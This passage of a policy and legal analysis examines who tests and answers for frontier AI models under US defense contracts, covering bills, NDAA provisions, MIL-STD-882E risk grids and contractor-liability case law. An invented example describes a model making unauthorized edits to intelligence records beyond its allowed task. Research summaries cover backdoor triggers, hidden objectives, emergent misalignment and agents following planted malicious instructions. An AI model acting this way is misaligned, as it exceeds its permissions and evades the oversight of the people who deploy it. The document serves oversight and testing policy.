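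Contracts can also change quickly and without the public knowing. OpenAI and the Pentagon negotiated their February agreement in a few days, and Altman later admitted the deal was "rushed". By March 2 he had posted an internal memo on X announcing amendments. According to Tillipman, no formal legal review prompted them. Hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees had signed an open letter supporting Anthropic, and a user boycott had helped push Claude to the top of the App Store. This pressure improved the wording, but the parties could weaken it just as quickly. Outsiders might never find out, since the government has blacked out parts of the later modifications.

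The published wording also leaves the ban's scope open to dispute, because it forbids only *intentional* domestic surveillance. Suppose an analyst asks the model to map a foreign company's contacts, and the answer includes profiles of 40 Americans. That could count as a breach or a by-product, depending on how the Pentagon describes the task. Tillipman argues that the government is the first and often the only interpreter of such terms, and that a supplier's remedies usually come too late to matter. In her July letter, Warren asked whether the eight companies' agreements allow incidental, non-targeted surveillance, which the published terms don't make clear.

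Warren also asked whether the Pentagon had offered any of the eight companies terms it did not offer Anthropic, and how it checks the accuracy of AI-generated targeting information. Congress would know the answers to some of these questions if it had written the terms.

Tillipman accepts that the Fourth Amendment, which limits searches, and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act apply to the government whatever a contract contains. She objects that officials and suppliers now decide privately how those older rules apply to AI. The administration is also removing many of the procurement rules that Congress did not write into statute, which leaves more to be settled in each negotiation. She wants Congress and the courts to settle these questions instead.

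### What the laws in force cover

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to naming a responsible party. It puts most duties on the "provider", which can be a public authority that has an AI system developed and puts it into service under its own name. A health ministry that commissions a chatbot and launches it as its own would therefore be the provider, and could not leave those duties to its contractor.

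But the Act does not apply to AI systems that serve exclusively military, defense or national security purposes, whoever builds or runs them. So it does not settle who is responsible for safety under most of the contracts discussed so far. If a ministry lent its military system to the police for ordinary police work, the Act would cover that use. The Act also covers a developer's general model if it is on sale in Europe, even if a defense ministry uses a tuned version.

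California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, but it does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a federal body and a developer. Its definition of catastrophic risk also excludes lawful activity of the federal government. The contract exception limits how far state law can constrain federal deals, because the parties can write the conflict into the contract themselves. For example, a clause forbidding the developer to disclose that a classified model exists would probably override a duty to publish a report about it.

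New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 also regulate developers. Under the US Constitution, a state cannot regulate the federal government's own operations, so it cannot make the Pentagon test a model. It can usually apply even-handed laws to companies that work for the government, such as a requirement that developers explain their safety practices.

Congress has already given the Pentagon some duties of its own through the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the defense bill it passes almost every year. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, describe nearly two dozen AI provisions in the fiscal 2026 version. One requires the department to develop a standard method for assessing its AI models by June 2027 and to assess its major systems by January 2028. Another requires it to set security standards for AI and apply them to contractors. The act also wrote into law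 the requirement to tell Congress within 30 days about any waiver of Directive 3000.09.

The assessment provision requires the client by law to test, which no contract made public so far does. But Congress set no minimum level of performance, so the department decides what counts as good enough. A "major" system is one with at least 500 users a year in the department, and Basumallik and colleagues worry that some of the most powerful systems may have far fewer. A model that helps 40 analysts choose targets could therefore be exempt from mandatory assessment, while a popular tool for drafting emails would have to be assessed.

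### A written approval and a named official

The U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (S. 4656) would go much further. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced the bill on June 2, and the Senate sent it to its Armed Services Committee. Section 3 would require the defense secretary to designate certain uses of AI as "high-consequence". These would have to include choosing targets for nuclear weapons, supporting decisions about lethal targets, cyber operations with effects outside the department's own systems, autonomous weapons, and some analysis of people inside the United States.

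Before such a system goes into operational use, an official no lower than an under secretary or the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must determine in writing that the department has met eight requirements. The department must:

- test the system under realistic conditions
- complete a legal and policy review
- document the intended missions and the known limitations and failure modes
- give trained operators clear procedures for overriding the system or switching it off
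- prepare a fallback in case the system fails
- keep logs that allow an investigation
- monitor the system after deployment
- provide suitable training and doctrine

The approval resembles the senior review under Directive 3000.09, with some important differences:

| | Directive 3000.09 | S. 4656, section 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Uses covered | Autonomous weapons | Also targeting support, some cyber operations and some domestic analysis |
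| Who approves | Three senior officials before development, and three before fielding | One senior official before operational use |
| Waiver | Deputy secretary can waive the review for urgent military need | None in the section |
| Notice to Congress | Within 30 days of a waiver, under the 2026 defense act | 15 days before a category of use begins, or up to 48 hours after it begins in extraordinary circumstances |
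| Substantial changes | New senior review | No new approval in the section |

The last row is a serious weakness for frontier models. Section 3 does not make clear whether the department would have needed a new approval when it replaced Claude inside Maven, or whether the old approval would have covered a model that nobody had tested when the official signed it.

Section 4 requires the secretary to ensure that each approved system has a clearly identified human decision-maker with authority to match the risk. That person must have training in how the system fails, the information to understand its important outputs where technically feasible, the practical ability to pause it or shut it down, and a procedure for escalating anomalies for further review. This is better than requiring only a signature, which would allow a commander to be named just to take the blame. But section 4 also allows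 an "accountable chain of decision-makers", and a long enough chain would again let officials blame one another.

Both sections put their duties on the government. The approving official needs to know the model's failure modes, yet neither section requires the developer to hand over its test results. Section 5 would require developers to report certain incidents and dangerous behavior, which helps if the developer considers the behavior reportable. A failure recorded in an ordinary test might still reach the official only if the contract requires it.

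Gillibrand's bill is more complete than the procurement rules in the range of agreements it covers. Its definition of a covered contract includes any "other agreement" for developing, fine-tuning, hosting or integrating AI for the department. That would include other transaction agreements and work on government-specific models.

### Whether the FRONTIER Act covers government-specific models

The other main bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), is more about developers. Representative Jay Obernolte introduced it in July with sponsors from both parties. It would create federal duties to publish safety frameworks, assess catastrophic risk and report incidents. The largest developers would also have to hire an outside organization, licensed by the Commerce Department, to assess their work at least every six months.

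No clause in the bill mentions government-specific models, but the definitions seem to include most of them. A frontier model is a broadly capable model whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including any later fine-tuning. If an agency uses a tuned version of a large commercial model, the computation used to train the original therefore counts toward the total. The bill doesn't cover models below the threshold, however capable they are, and the Commerce Department could only raise the threshold. That is a strange choice when developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount of computation.

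Selling an agency access to such a model probably counts as "deploying" it, which requires the developer to publish a report on the model and its risks. A developer that deploys confidentially for national security reasons can delay publication until it deploys the model openly, provided it sends the report to the Commerce Department by the time of the confidential deployment. If a version never leaves classified networks, its report may never be published, but it would still be read by officials at the Commerce Department, whose mission does not depend on the model.

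A company could argue that a prototype agreement falls outside the duty, because giving someone a model mainly to develop or evaluate it does not count as deployment under the bill. That argument would be weak once soldiers relied on the prototype in operations, but the bill sets no date or number of users at which a prototype becomes a deployed model.

The larger exception is in the definition of catastrophic risk, which leaves out "lawful activity of the Federal Government", as California's law does. The developer would have to assess whether a thief could use its model to build a biological weapon, but not what a lawful military operation might do with it. Even without the exception, the definition would leave out many military accidents, because it covers only help with certain weapons, a model that evades control, and serious acts without meaningful human oversight. If a model recommended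 the wrong building and an officer approved the strike after a proper review, the deaths would not count, however many there were.

An emergency order would affect government versions more directly. The commerce secretary could suspend a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk, and the suspension would normally extend to fine-tuned versions. If the original model began evading its developer's control, an agency could lose the use of its fine-tuned copy at the same time. The exception for lawful federal activity would probably prevent the secretary from using an order simply to stop a military use.

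The bill would also bar states from setting their own requirements for developers on catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, the sponsor's summary lists the California, New York and Illinois laws among those it would displace. States could still regulate how they buy and use AI themselves. For federal contracts, this trade looks favorable overall, because state laws have little power over them and the Commerce Department would at least receive a report.

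### Secrecy, delay and self-policing

Military officials can object that open legislation suits public matters, while the facts that determine whether a model is safe are often secret. A published list of failure modes would help an enemy cause those failures. Supporters of legislation can reply that a law can be public even if the facts it governs are not. Congress legislated for secret surveillance in the 1970s, and S. 4656 would send its notices to the armed services committees instead of publishing them.

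The reply works for allocating duties, but less well for checking whether officials carry them out. Committee members get a notice about a *category* of use, and under section 3 the notice consists of a summary of the testing. They may not have the staff to notice what the summary omits. People inside the program are then the most likely to raise an alarm. The FRONTIER Act would let anyone report an incident confidentially to the Commerce Department, but *Congress moves at tech pace* criticizes the bill for dropping the whistleblower protections in an earlier draft, the Great American AI Act. Without them, an employee with a security clearance who reports a problem could lose both job and clearance.

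The objection that legislation is slow is harder to answer. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that Congress has introduced many AI bills and enacted few. After an incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face, Kelley (2026) reported in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* that Suhas Subramanyam, one of the act's sponsors, wanted the committee to take it up in September and add language on containing AI systems. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) still listed the bill as pending in committee in September. Bills that do not pass by early January lapse with the current Congress, and their sponsors have to start again.

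Even the duties Congress has enacted are slow to carry out compared with how quickly models change. The Pentagon has a year and a half to design its standard assessment, and then seven months to assess its major systems. Under Hegseth's 30-day target for new models, the department may replace a model several times before assessing any version.

Supporters of legislation can reply that a rule about who signs does not go out of date when a new model arrives, unlike a rule about which test the model must pass. Basumallik and colleagues suggest that any detailed rules Congress writes on autonomous weapons could expire after one or two years, which would force Congress to revisit them. The annual defense bill also gives Congress a regular chance to make changes. The House and Senate drafts for fiscal 2027 both contain rules on autonomous weapons, and the House version would require procedures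 to identify the commanders responsible for authorizing, supervising and ending the use of force. These are good answers to the worry about rigidity, but they do not help with contracts the Pentagon signs while the bills are pending.

Politics may speed up legislation. CyberScoop's *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* (2026) reported on December 2 that House Democrats, who take control of the chamber in January, plan to investigate AI companies and push for new rules. Frontier models had carried out hacks on their own during testing. Republicans complained that the government was not enforcing existing laws.

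That complaint is relevant to the third objection, that a law about government AI leaves the government to police itself. Under S. 4656, the defense secretary decides which additional uses are high-consequence, and a senior Pentagon official approves them. The requirements apply only "as appropriate to the application", so some could be skipped. The FRONTIER Act relies on the commerce secretary, who serves the same president as the defense secretary. Its exception for *lawful* federal activity also raises Tillipman's problem again, because the government would usually be the first to decide what is lawful.

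The department's record under the existing law is hard to judge. Congress told it to set up a committee on advanced AI by April 1, 2026. Basumallik and colleagues found no public sign by June 30 that it had done so, though the law did not require an announcement. The committee has no dedicated staff or budget, and the researchers fear that its senior members will delegate the work to people with less authority.

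Even so, a statute that the government enforces on itself is stronger than a policy it wrote for itself. If Congress passed section 3, Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board could not waive the written approval, though it can waive a testing rule that exists only in department policy. The FRONTIER Act would also let state attorneys general sue developers for up to $1 million for each day of a violation. They could sue only over the developer's duties, so no one outside the federal government could act against an agency that ignored its own duties.

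### The invented example under these laws

None of these texts clearly covers the model that rewrote 212 intelligence records. The EU's AI Act does not apply to a system used only for national security. California's law and the FRONTIER Act mainly concern catastrophes, and the $3 million repair bill was far below the FRONTIER Act's financial threshold of $1 billion in damage. The 2026 defense act would require an assessment only if the agency belonged to the Pentagon and at least 500 people used the model, and then not until January 2028. Section 3 of S. 4656 would also apply only if the agency were part of the Pentagon, and finding duplicate records would probably not count as a high-consequence use unless the records fed decisions about targets.

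If section 3 had applied to the May 29 signature, an under secretary or someone of at least that rank would have had to ensure that the department had documented the model's failure modes and tested it in realistic conditions, which would have meant connecting the write tool. Reading only the main report would not have been enough. Under section 4, a named person would have had the practical ability to cut off the model's access on October 1.

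The developer could still have left the three unauthorized edits in an appendix, unless legislators legally required it to send failed tests to the official who signs. Legislators would also have to choose which systems the rule covered. A threshold of 500 users would have exempted this model if only a small team of analysts used it.

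## Who is able to test the model the client will use

A test required by law or contract helps only if it covers the system people will use. That system includes the model's weights, the instructions an integrator gives the model, the filters around it, the tools it can call and the files it reads. In the invented example, the developer's 400 runs covered the tuned model but not the integrator's write tool or the agency's real records. The results a developer publishes for its commercial model usually cover even less of what an agency will use.

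### Why test results may not carry over

Researchers have closely studied how fine-tuning a model on new data affects its safety, which they usually measure by the share of harmful requests it carries out instead of refusing. Harmless training data can raise that share a great deal. Qi, Zeng, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on a public collection of ordinary instructions and answers. The share of their harmful test requests that received fully harmful answers rose from 5.5% to 31.8%. For Meta's much smaller Llama-2-7B, it rose from 0.3% to 16.1%.

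Later work found the same pattern with other data. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) reports that Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B became easier to misuse after training on school mathematics, film reviews or computer code, and easier still when the researchers mixed in harmful examples. *Beyond Token-Level Guidance* (2026) cites evidence of the problem in models specialized for biomedicine, finance and law, and a model tuned for intelligence work is specialized in the same way. The likely reason, according to the review of earlier studies in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026), is that safety training mostly affects the first few words of an answer and depends on a small part of the network, so further training can easily undo it.

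Tuning can also change behavior that has no obvious connection with the training data. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan, Warncke and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security holes and did not tell the user. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the tuned model gave harmful or hostile answers, such as praise for AI ruling over humans, about 20% of the time. The original model almost never did, and a version trained on secure code did not show the effect.

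Most of these experiments used small or old models, and developers may protect current ones better during tuning. A developer can also repeat its safety training and tests afterwards, and Anthropic says Claude Gov went through the same tests as its other models. *EnchTable* (2025) proposes a way to restore a tuned model's safety without retraining it. But *When Safety Routing Breaks* and *Safety Offset Learning*, both from autumn 2026, still treat harmless fine-tuning as a safety risk. The experiments mostly measure answers to harmful requests, not the unauthorized editing that caused the trouble in the invented example. They are good evidence that a tuned model needs its own tests, but they don't show that it will be worse in every way.

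When an agency orders fewer refusals, the model's safety behavior changes, so the old refusal results no longer apply. A useful test includes both requests the model should answer and requests it should still refuse, because the overall refusal rate does not distinguish between them. The client has to write many of the requests the model should answer, because it knows what its analysts legitimately ask for.

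A model's behavior can change without further training. In July 2025 xAI's Grok praised Adolf Hitler and called itself MechaHitler. Khlaaf, the AI Now engineer, told DefenseScoop that xAI had caused this by updating the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. In a platform like Maven the integrator may write those instructions, so it could change the model's behavior without the developer knowing. New tools make the same mistake more harmful, since an unauthorized edit to a live record, unlike one to a dummy file, can get a traveler detained.

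Classified work makes the model harder to test, since the developer's testers may never see the real documents. Betley and colleagues trained a model that misbehaved only when the request contained a code word, so any test without that word would have missed the misbehavior. Nobody has shown that classified documents act as a trigger in a government model, but good results on unclassified material cannot rule it out.

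### How defense contracting splits testing

The Pentagon has bought dangerous machines for a long time, and for major weapons it does not let one party do all the testing. The work falls into three stages:

| Stage | Who runs it | What it should establish | Equivalent for the invented model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor's analysis and tests | The company that builds the system | Whether the design meets the specification, and which hazards remain | The developer's 400 runs on dummy files |
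| Developmental tests | The government's program office and test centers | Whether the system meets the requirement, and where it breaks | The agency repeats the runs with the write tool and a copy of its records |
| Operational tests | An independent test agency in each military service | Whether ordinary users can do the job with it in realistic conditions | Analysts use the model on real tasks for a few weeks while testers check the logs |

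For major weapons, the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) oversees the third stage from outside the services. Federal law also bars the contractor's staff from operational tests of major programs, except in jobs they would do in combat. Khlaaf told DefenseScoop that an independent assessment of a company's claims has always been a core requirement for military and safety-critical systems. The developer can still find most of the faults in the first stage, but it does not decide whether it has found enough.

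Frontier models fit this arrangement badly. DOT&E oversees weapon programs, and a model that sorts intelligence records is not a weapon. The public parts of the 2025 agreements include some of the first stage, most clearly in OpenAI's task of testing and refining "mission models", but do not mention independent operational tests. The three stages can also take years, while Hegseth wants new models in users' hands within 30 days of release.

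Software is cheaper to retest than a missile, which partly solves the speed problem. An agency with 4,000 saved tasks and a reliable way to grade the answers could test every new version overnight. But someone has to write those tasks and update them when analysts start using the model for something new.

The department does not always agree with outsiders about what is wrong with its testing. In December 2025 GAO made 13 recommendations on weapons testing, and the department agreed with seven, partly agreed with five and rejected one.

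### Severity, probability and who must sign

The Pentagon's system safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, gives engineers a grid for deciding how serious a fault is once testers have found it. They judge how much harm a hazard could do and how likely that harm is, then read off the level of risk. The percentages below come from examples in the standard's appendix.

| Probability | Catastrophic: death, or a loss of $10 million or more | Critical: permanent partial disability, or a loss of $1 million to $10 million | Marginal: injury with lost work days, or a loss of $100,000 to $1 million | Negligible: anything smaller |
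|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent: 10% or more | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable: 1% to 10% | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional: 0.1% to 1% | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote: one in a million to 0.1% | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable: less than one in a million | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

The level of risk determines who may accept it under the department's rule, according to a 2012 briefing hosted by the National Defense Industrial Association. The program manager can accept low and medium risks. Serious risks must be accepted by the program executive officer, who oversees a group of programs, and high risks by the component acquisition executive, who runs buying for a whole military service or agency. A representative of the users must also formally agree to any serious or high risk.

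If the invented agency belonged to the Pentagon and followed the standard, the hazard would count as critical because the damage cost $3 million to repair. The developer saw unauthorized edits in 3 of 400 runs (0.75%), but that rate isn't enough to determine who should have signed. The last two rows of the table below assume that one unauthorized edit in 20 is bad enough to cost $3 million.

| How the testers count | Probability | Level of risk | Who must accept it |
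|---|---|---|---|
| Each task, as if every unauthorized edit cost $3 million | 0.75%, occasional | Serious | Program executive officer |
| The same, at the top of the likely range for 3 in 400 | 2.2%, probable | High | Component acquisition executive |
| Each task, counting only the costly edits | 0.04%, remote | Medium | Program manager |
| At least one costly edit in 1,000 tasks | 31%, frequent | High | Component acquisition executive |

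The same test could therefore have sent the decision to any of three officials. The last row seems the fairest, because the standard describes probability over the life of a system and analysts would soon give the model 1,000 tasks. But a program manager in a hurry would have a reason to prefer the third. The contract or the agency's test plan should set the unit of exposure before anyone runs the test.

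No party in the example could have filled in the grid alone, since each held only part of the evidence. The grid has no column for a wrongful detention, because the standard defines severity by death, injury, environmental damage and financial loss. If an altered record could lead to an air strike, the hazard would be rated catastrophic.

The standard has a separate rule for software, because engineers find it hard to estimate the probability of a software failure. The rule is based on how much control the software has and how bad a failure could be. The most demanding level covers software that can cause critical harm with no chance for anyone to step in, and it requires in-depth safety testing and an analysis of the software's requirements, architecture, design and code. If the program skips any of that work, it must record the risk as high. A large model's behavior comes from its weights,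 so engineers cannot work it out by reading the code, and an agency without the weights and training records cannot even attempt an equivalent analysis. A strict reading of the standard would therefore rate the invented model, which could rewrite records with nobody checking, as high risk by default.

The standard also ranks the possible remedies, with designing a hazard out first and warnings and training last. Giving the model read-only access would have designed out this hazard and made the argument about the percentages unnecessary.

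According to the NDIA briefing, a risk acceptance is valid only for a given configuration, set of operating limits and environment. This rule addresses the transfer problem. If the agency had accepted the risk of a read-only model on May 29, connecting the write tool on June 1 would have required a new signature. The approval in S. 4656, the Senate bill, has no comparable rule for later changes.

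### Whether the Pentagon has the testers

The Pentagon's AI office has given outsiders little reason for confidence in its testing. When DefenseScoop asked how it had vetted the four companies' models before the 2025 awards, a defense official referred to "risk management practices throughout the technology lifecycle". Shanahan, who once ran the office's predecessor, told DefenseScoop he had talked about testing in that job without discussing anything sensitive. The office may have done more than it was willing to describe, but Khlaaf said proper testing usually takes much longer than the department took over these awards. Based on published results, she also doubted that the models would meet the usual thresholds for critical military settings.

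In its answer to DefenseScoop, Anthropic cited an international certification for responsible AI and public leaderboards that rank models on resisting manipulation and not making things up. The leaderboards tested commercial models, and the certification covers how the company manages AI rather than how any model behaves, so neither is evidence about a Claude model tuned on the department's data.

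The department has meanwhile shrunk its independent test office. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to cut work that the law did not require, arguing in the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) that this work did not support "operational agility or resource efficiency". The appendix to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) lists 89 authorized civilian posts in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 by January 2026. The group that assesses cybersecurity, the closest to AI work, went from 10 posts to 5 and then back to 9. The office oversaw 265 weapon programs in fiscal 2024 and 173 in fiscal 2025, though GAO found several reasons for the drop.

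The remaining staff told GAO that they had more programs to cover, or programs outside their expertise, or both. They thought troops were now more likely to receive weapons with undocumented faults. They also lost access to test data for about two months, when work stopped on a support contract, and had a shortage of secure space for classified work, which would be a particular problem for testing AI on classified networks. The cuts streamlined some processes, and the department has since restored enough posts to increase the number remaining in June 2025 by half. As of June 2026 the office was still studying how many people it needed.

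Most fast-track programs do not get this oversight. Scanlon (2026) reports in *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* that DOT&E was overseeing just 15 of about 110 programs on the department's streamlined "middle tier" pathway in February 2026. Congress had given the office $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to expand that work. Staff worried that the services could choose the pathway to avoid some tests. An AI prototype that is not a weapon program is even further outside the office's oversight.

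Outsiders can no longer easily see what the office finds. In August 2026, Terrill (2026), in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*, reported that the office had removed all its public reports from its website, and Senator Warren and Representative Donald Norcross demanded an explanation. Congress has protected certain cyber red teams, which attack the department's own systems to find weaknesses. The department cannot eliminate them without first giving Congress a specified certification, according to Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). These teams could probably learn to attack an AI agent, though that would cover only part of the testing.

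#### The team that section 1533 requires

To fill this gap, Congress gave the Defense Department until June 1, 2026 to set up a team for assessing AI models. The requirement is in Section 1533 of the fiscal 2026 defense act, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025). By June 2027, the team must write a standard assessment method that includes performance standards, test procedures, security requirements and rules for documenting how developers built a model. The team must also match the depth of assessment to the risk of each use. The department must brief Congress within 30 days of each milestone.

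The duty to match depth to risk is the most promising part, because it would make a model that changes records harder to approve than one that drafts memos. The documentation requirement could also give the department the developer's evidence, if contracts oblige developers to supply it.

The team's leadership is a weakness because its head is the department's Chief Digital and AI Officer, whose office also exists to get AI into use quickly. The office promises speed and "calculated risks" in its mission statement (CDAO). The team includes officials from technology and buying offices across the department, but the law does not require a member from DOT&E. An adoption office can test well, and it may care more than anyone about whether a model works. But it will find it hard to announce that a model it has just delivered to thousands of users is not good enough.

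The law also excludes systems that the department uses only for research, development or testing. Basumallik and colleagues point out that these may include the department's most advanced AI. The exclusion would be harmless if every prototype had to pass an assessment before operational use, but the deadline for assessing existing major systems is January 2028, and a prototype could be in daily use long before then.

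Another provision may matter more for an intelligence agency like the invented one. Section 6603 of the same act (AGORA, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6603*) directs the chief AI officer of the intelligence agencies to set testing standards in proportion to risk, and standards for secure computing environments where agencies can test a model before they buy it. The client could then run its own tests on classified material while it can still refuse the product. However, the section gives no deadline, and the common uses it lists, translation and recognizing objects in images, need quite different tests from an agent that edits databases.

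Limited testing capacity is a wider problem in government. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) found that federal agencies had reportedly more than doubled their use of AI between 2023 and 2024. Agencies said the difficulties of buying AI included getting access to experts and testing early and continuously.

### What the Commerce Department's evaluators test

The government also has AI testers who do not work for the buyer. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), evaluates leading models. In September 2025 it published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were, on average, 12 times as likely as agents built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from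 the user's task. This kind of test would suit an agency whose model reads captured documents, since an enemy could plant instructions in them.

In October 2026 the data company Scale AI published DualChem, a set of test questions made in partnership with the center to help agencies judge the chemistry risks of AI models (FedScoop, *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, 2026). In July the standards agency NIST, also in the Commerce Department, launched a platform that grades models on data the developers have not seen, which makes it harder for them to train a model to the test (Kelley, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, 2026). In August the White House finalized a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities (Stanciuc, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*, 2026) but did not publish it (CBS News, *White House framework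 for testing AI models remains hidden*).

Tests of chemistry and hacking mostly measure what a malicious person could do with a general model, not how often a tuned model edits a file without permission. Section 1533 tells the Pentagon's team to write procedures for using other agencies' assessments. Reusing a good test saves time, but a department under pressure to deploy could treat a good chemistry score as evidence of how the model will behave in intelligence work.

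The center's independence is also in doubt. In June the administration reportedly told it to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do (Hsiao 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that officials at the center had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The administration may have sound security reasons for secrecy, but the president is in charge of both the center and the department that buys the models.

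Foreign evaluators may not be able to test the model the client will use. Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) described a report that the White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before companies shared new models with partners. Even if British testers had full access to the commercial models, they would be unlikely to get a version tuned on American secrets.

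### Evidence that would show who can do the job

The most direct way to find out who can test a model is to plant a fault in one and see who discovers it. Marks, Treutlein, Bricken and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, tried this at Anthropic. They trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and gave it to four teams that did not know the goal. The three teams with access to the weights and training data found the goal. The fourth could only send the model requests, as an ordinary customer would, and failed to find it.

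The trial involved only four teams and one model, so it is weak evidence. An agency that uses a model through a portal is in the same position as the fourth team, and Anthropic says it does not share its weights. If larger trials gave the same result, an agency could not take over the search for hidden faults without the weights or the developer's help.

A trial comparing who can find faults in a model built for a government would need several kinds of fault. A neutral evaluator could plant one that appears only with certain tools, one that appears only with classified documents, and one that anybody could find with patience. The developer, the agency and an outside evaluator would then get the same amount of time to search. The developer would probably do best on the third kind, and the agency might do best on the second, but nobody has published such a trial for a government-specific model.

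Before a model enters service, each party could also write down how often it expects a particular failure, and later check that figure against the logs. If the developer predicted 0.75% and the logged rate was 3%, its test results had not carried over to real use. To make this comparison, the developer would need the logs, or at least a count of failures, and the invented agency provided neither.

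Testing also takes many runs. If a retrained model made no unauthorized edits in 400 runs, its true rate could still be about 0.75%, the rate the developer saw before retraining. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 runs with no unauthorized edits. An agency that cannot run that many realistic tasks before the next model version arrives will always have test results for an older model.

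*Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) argues that nobody should accept high-stakes AI outputs on "institutional faith" alone. The same caution applies when a developer or a department vouches for its own testing.

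## Who pays when a contracted model does harm

When a fault causes harm, whether testing missed it or an official accepted it after testing found it, the contract can settle who pays for the client's own losses, such as the $3 million the invented agency spent restoring its records. But the detained traveler's claim depends on whom the law lets him sue.

In the United States, an injured person usually cannot sue the government. Nobody can sue the federal government without its consent, and Congress gave only partial consent in the Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946. The act lets people sue over negligence by federal employees, but it excludes claims over decisions that involve policy judgment, combat in wartime and harm suffered in a foreign country. A separate court-made rule bars members of the armed forces from suing the government for injuries they suffer in the course of service. Injured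 people and their families therefore often sue the company that made the equipment.

### The government contractor defense

The leading case on suing the manufacturer is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp.* (1988). David Boyle, a Marine helicopter copilot, survived a crash off the Virginia coast in 1983 but drowned because he could not escape the helicopter. His father argued that the manufacturer, Sikorsky, had designed the emergency hatch badly. It opened outward, so water pressure held it shut underwater, and other equipment obstructed the handle. A jury awarded the father $725,000.

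By five votes to four, the justices created what lawyers now call the government contractor defense. State law cannot make a supplier pay for a design defect in military equipment if:

1. the government approved "reasonably precise specifications" for the design,
2. the supplier built the equipment to match them, and
3. the supplier told the government about any danger that it knew of and officials did not.

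The justices then sent the case back, because the appeals judges might have weighed evidence that a jury should have weighed.

Justice Scalia, writing for the majority, started with the government's own immunity. Choosing a design for military equipment often means trading safety against combat effectiveness, and the Tort Claims Act protects such choices from lawsuits. A suit against the manufacturer would challenge the same choice, and manufacturers would raise their prices to cover the risk. The conditions on specifications and conformity limit the defense to features that a government officer considered. The warning condition is meant to keep a company from gaining by hiding what it knows.

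Scalia also gave examples of cases the defense would not cover. If an officer orders stock helicopters by model number, the government has no real interest in which way the hatch opens, so the manufacturer gets no protection. An air conditioner manufacturer also gets no protection if the government specifies how much the unit must cool but not how to build it.

Both examples carry over to AI fairly directly. An agency that uses the ordinary commercial version of a model through a portal has in effect ordered it by model number, so the developer would have a weak claim to the defense. A developer that tunes a model to an agency's written requirements has a better claim. The defense is therefore most useful for custom models, which the fewest outsiders have tried. *The Dual-Use AI Boom*, a legal analysis of AI companies entering the defense market, calls Boyle "meaningful protection" for suppliers.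 That seems right for a company that builds to a detailed government design, but the parts of the AI agreements now public contain nothing so detailed.

Justice Brennan's dissent anticipated many current worries about AI contracts. He thought that government approval might amount to "no more than a rubber stamp" by an officer without the expertise to find the defect. He also objected that the defense would protect a contractor who had missed even a blatant defect. Lower courts have partly met the first objection. In *Trevino v. General Dynamics* (1989), for example, a federal appeals court held that an official's signature on a design counts as approval only if the government actually reviewed the design. Such a review might be hard to show if an agency accepted a model within 30 days of its public release.

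The argument about prices is weaker than it looks. In the invented example, the expected loss from the fault was $1.2 million a year, or 3% of the $40 million contract price. If the developer had been liable and had added the whole sum to its bid, the agency would have paid about 3% more, and a rival with a safer model could have bid less. Under Boyle, the government saves that 3%, but bid prices no longer help it tell which model is more dangerous.

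### Orders, permissions and the Hencely ruling

An older case protects contractors that carry out work rather than supply goods. In *Yearsley v. W. A. Ross Construction Co.* (1940), a company building dikes on the Missouri River for the government washed away part of a landowner's property. The Supreme Court held that a contractor is not liable for doing what the government validly authorized, though this protection does not cover acts that exceed the contractor's authority.

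Some appeals courts later went much further for contractors in war zones. They barred state-law claims arising from combat activities if the contractor took part in them under military command, even if it had disobeyed the military. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected that rule by six votes to three in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* on April 22, 2026.

The case arose from a suicide bombing at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan in 2016. The bomber, a Taliban operative, worked on the base for a subcontractor of Fluor, an engineering company. He killed five people and wounded 17, including Winston Hencely, a soldier who had stopped to question him. The Army blamed the attack mainly on Fluor's poor supervision. The company had let the bomber check out tools he did not need for his job, and he had walked around the base unescorted for almost an hour. Hencely sued Fluor for negligence, and the lower courts dismissed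 the case because of where the attack had happened.

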